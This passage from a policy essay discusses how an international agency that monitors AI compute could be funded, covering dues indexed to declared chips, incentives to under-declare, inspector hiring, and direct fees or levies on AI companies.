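The choice of index also affects behaviour. If a country's dues rise with the number of chips it declares, it has a small incentive to declare fewer, and inspectors rely on those declarations. Spread over chips with the power of 50 million H100s, inspection and monitoring would cost about $10 a year per H100 equivalent, while an H100-class chip costs about $30,000. A country that hid chips would more likely be hiding a training run than saving on its dues. A fee per submission could have a worse effect, because a lab might call a new model a minor update to avoid paying,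 so the agency would have to decide for itself what counted as new.

An automatic increase would also weaken the agency's incentive to save money. The operator of the Consolidated Audit Trail would have had much less reason to cut its cost per event if its income had risen with the number of events. To limit this problem, members could recalculate the unit costs every few years, or let the budget grow somewhat more slowly than the quantity it is tied to.

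Last year's number of data centres is a poor guide to how many inspectors the agency will need next year, and inspectors take months to recruit and train. The Federal Reserve ran short of supervisors in the financial crisis partly because its hiring lagged behind the risks. Data centres take time to build, so the agency could base its budget on those under construction and start hiring before they open.

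Indexing changes only what members owe, but the IAEA's 2026 crisis came from unpaid dues. Collecting fees directly from companies would reduce that risk. Curl estimates that about 45 AI companies paying roughly $200,000 each for an audit would bring in $10 million a year. That would cover only about 3% of the inspection agency's costs, but the fees could be much higher. A 0.4% levy on the costs of just Anthropic and OpenAI would pay for the whole monitoring agency.

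Each government would have to pass a law making its companies pay, and could later repeal it or tell them to stop. But a government would have to act to stop companies from paying what they already owe, whereas it can fall behind on its own dues by doing nothing.
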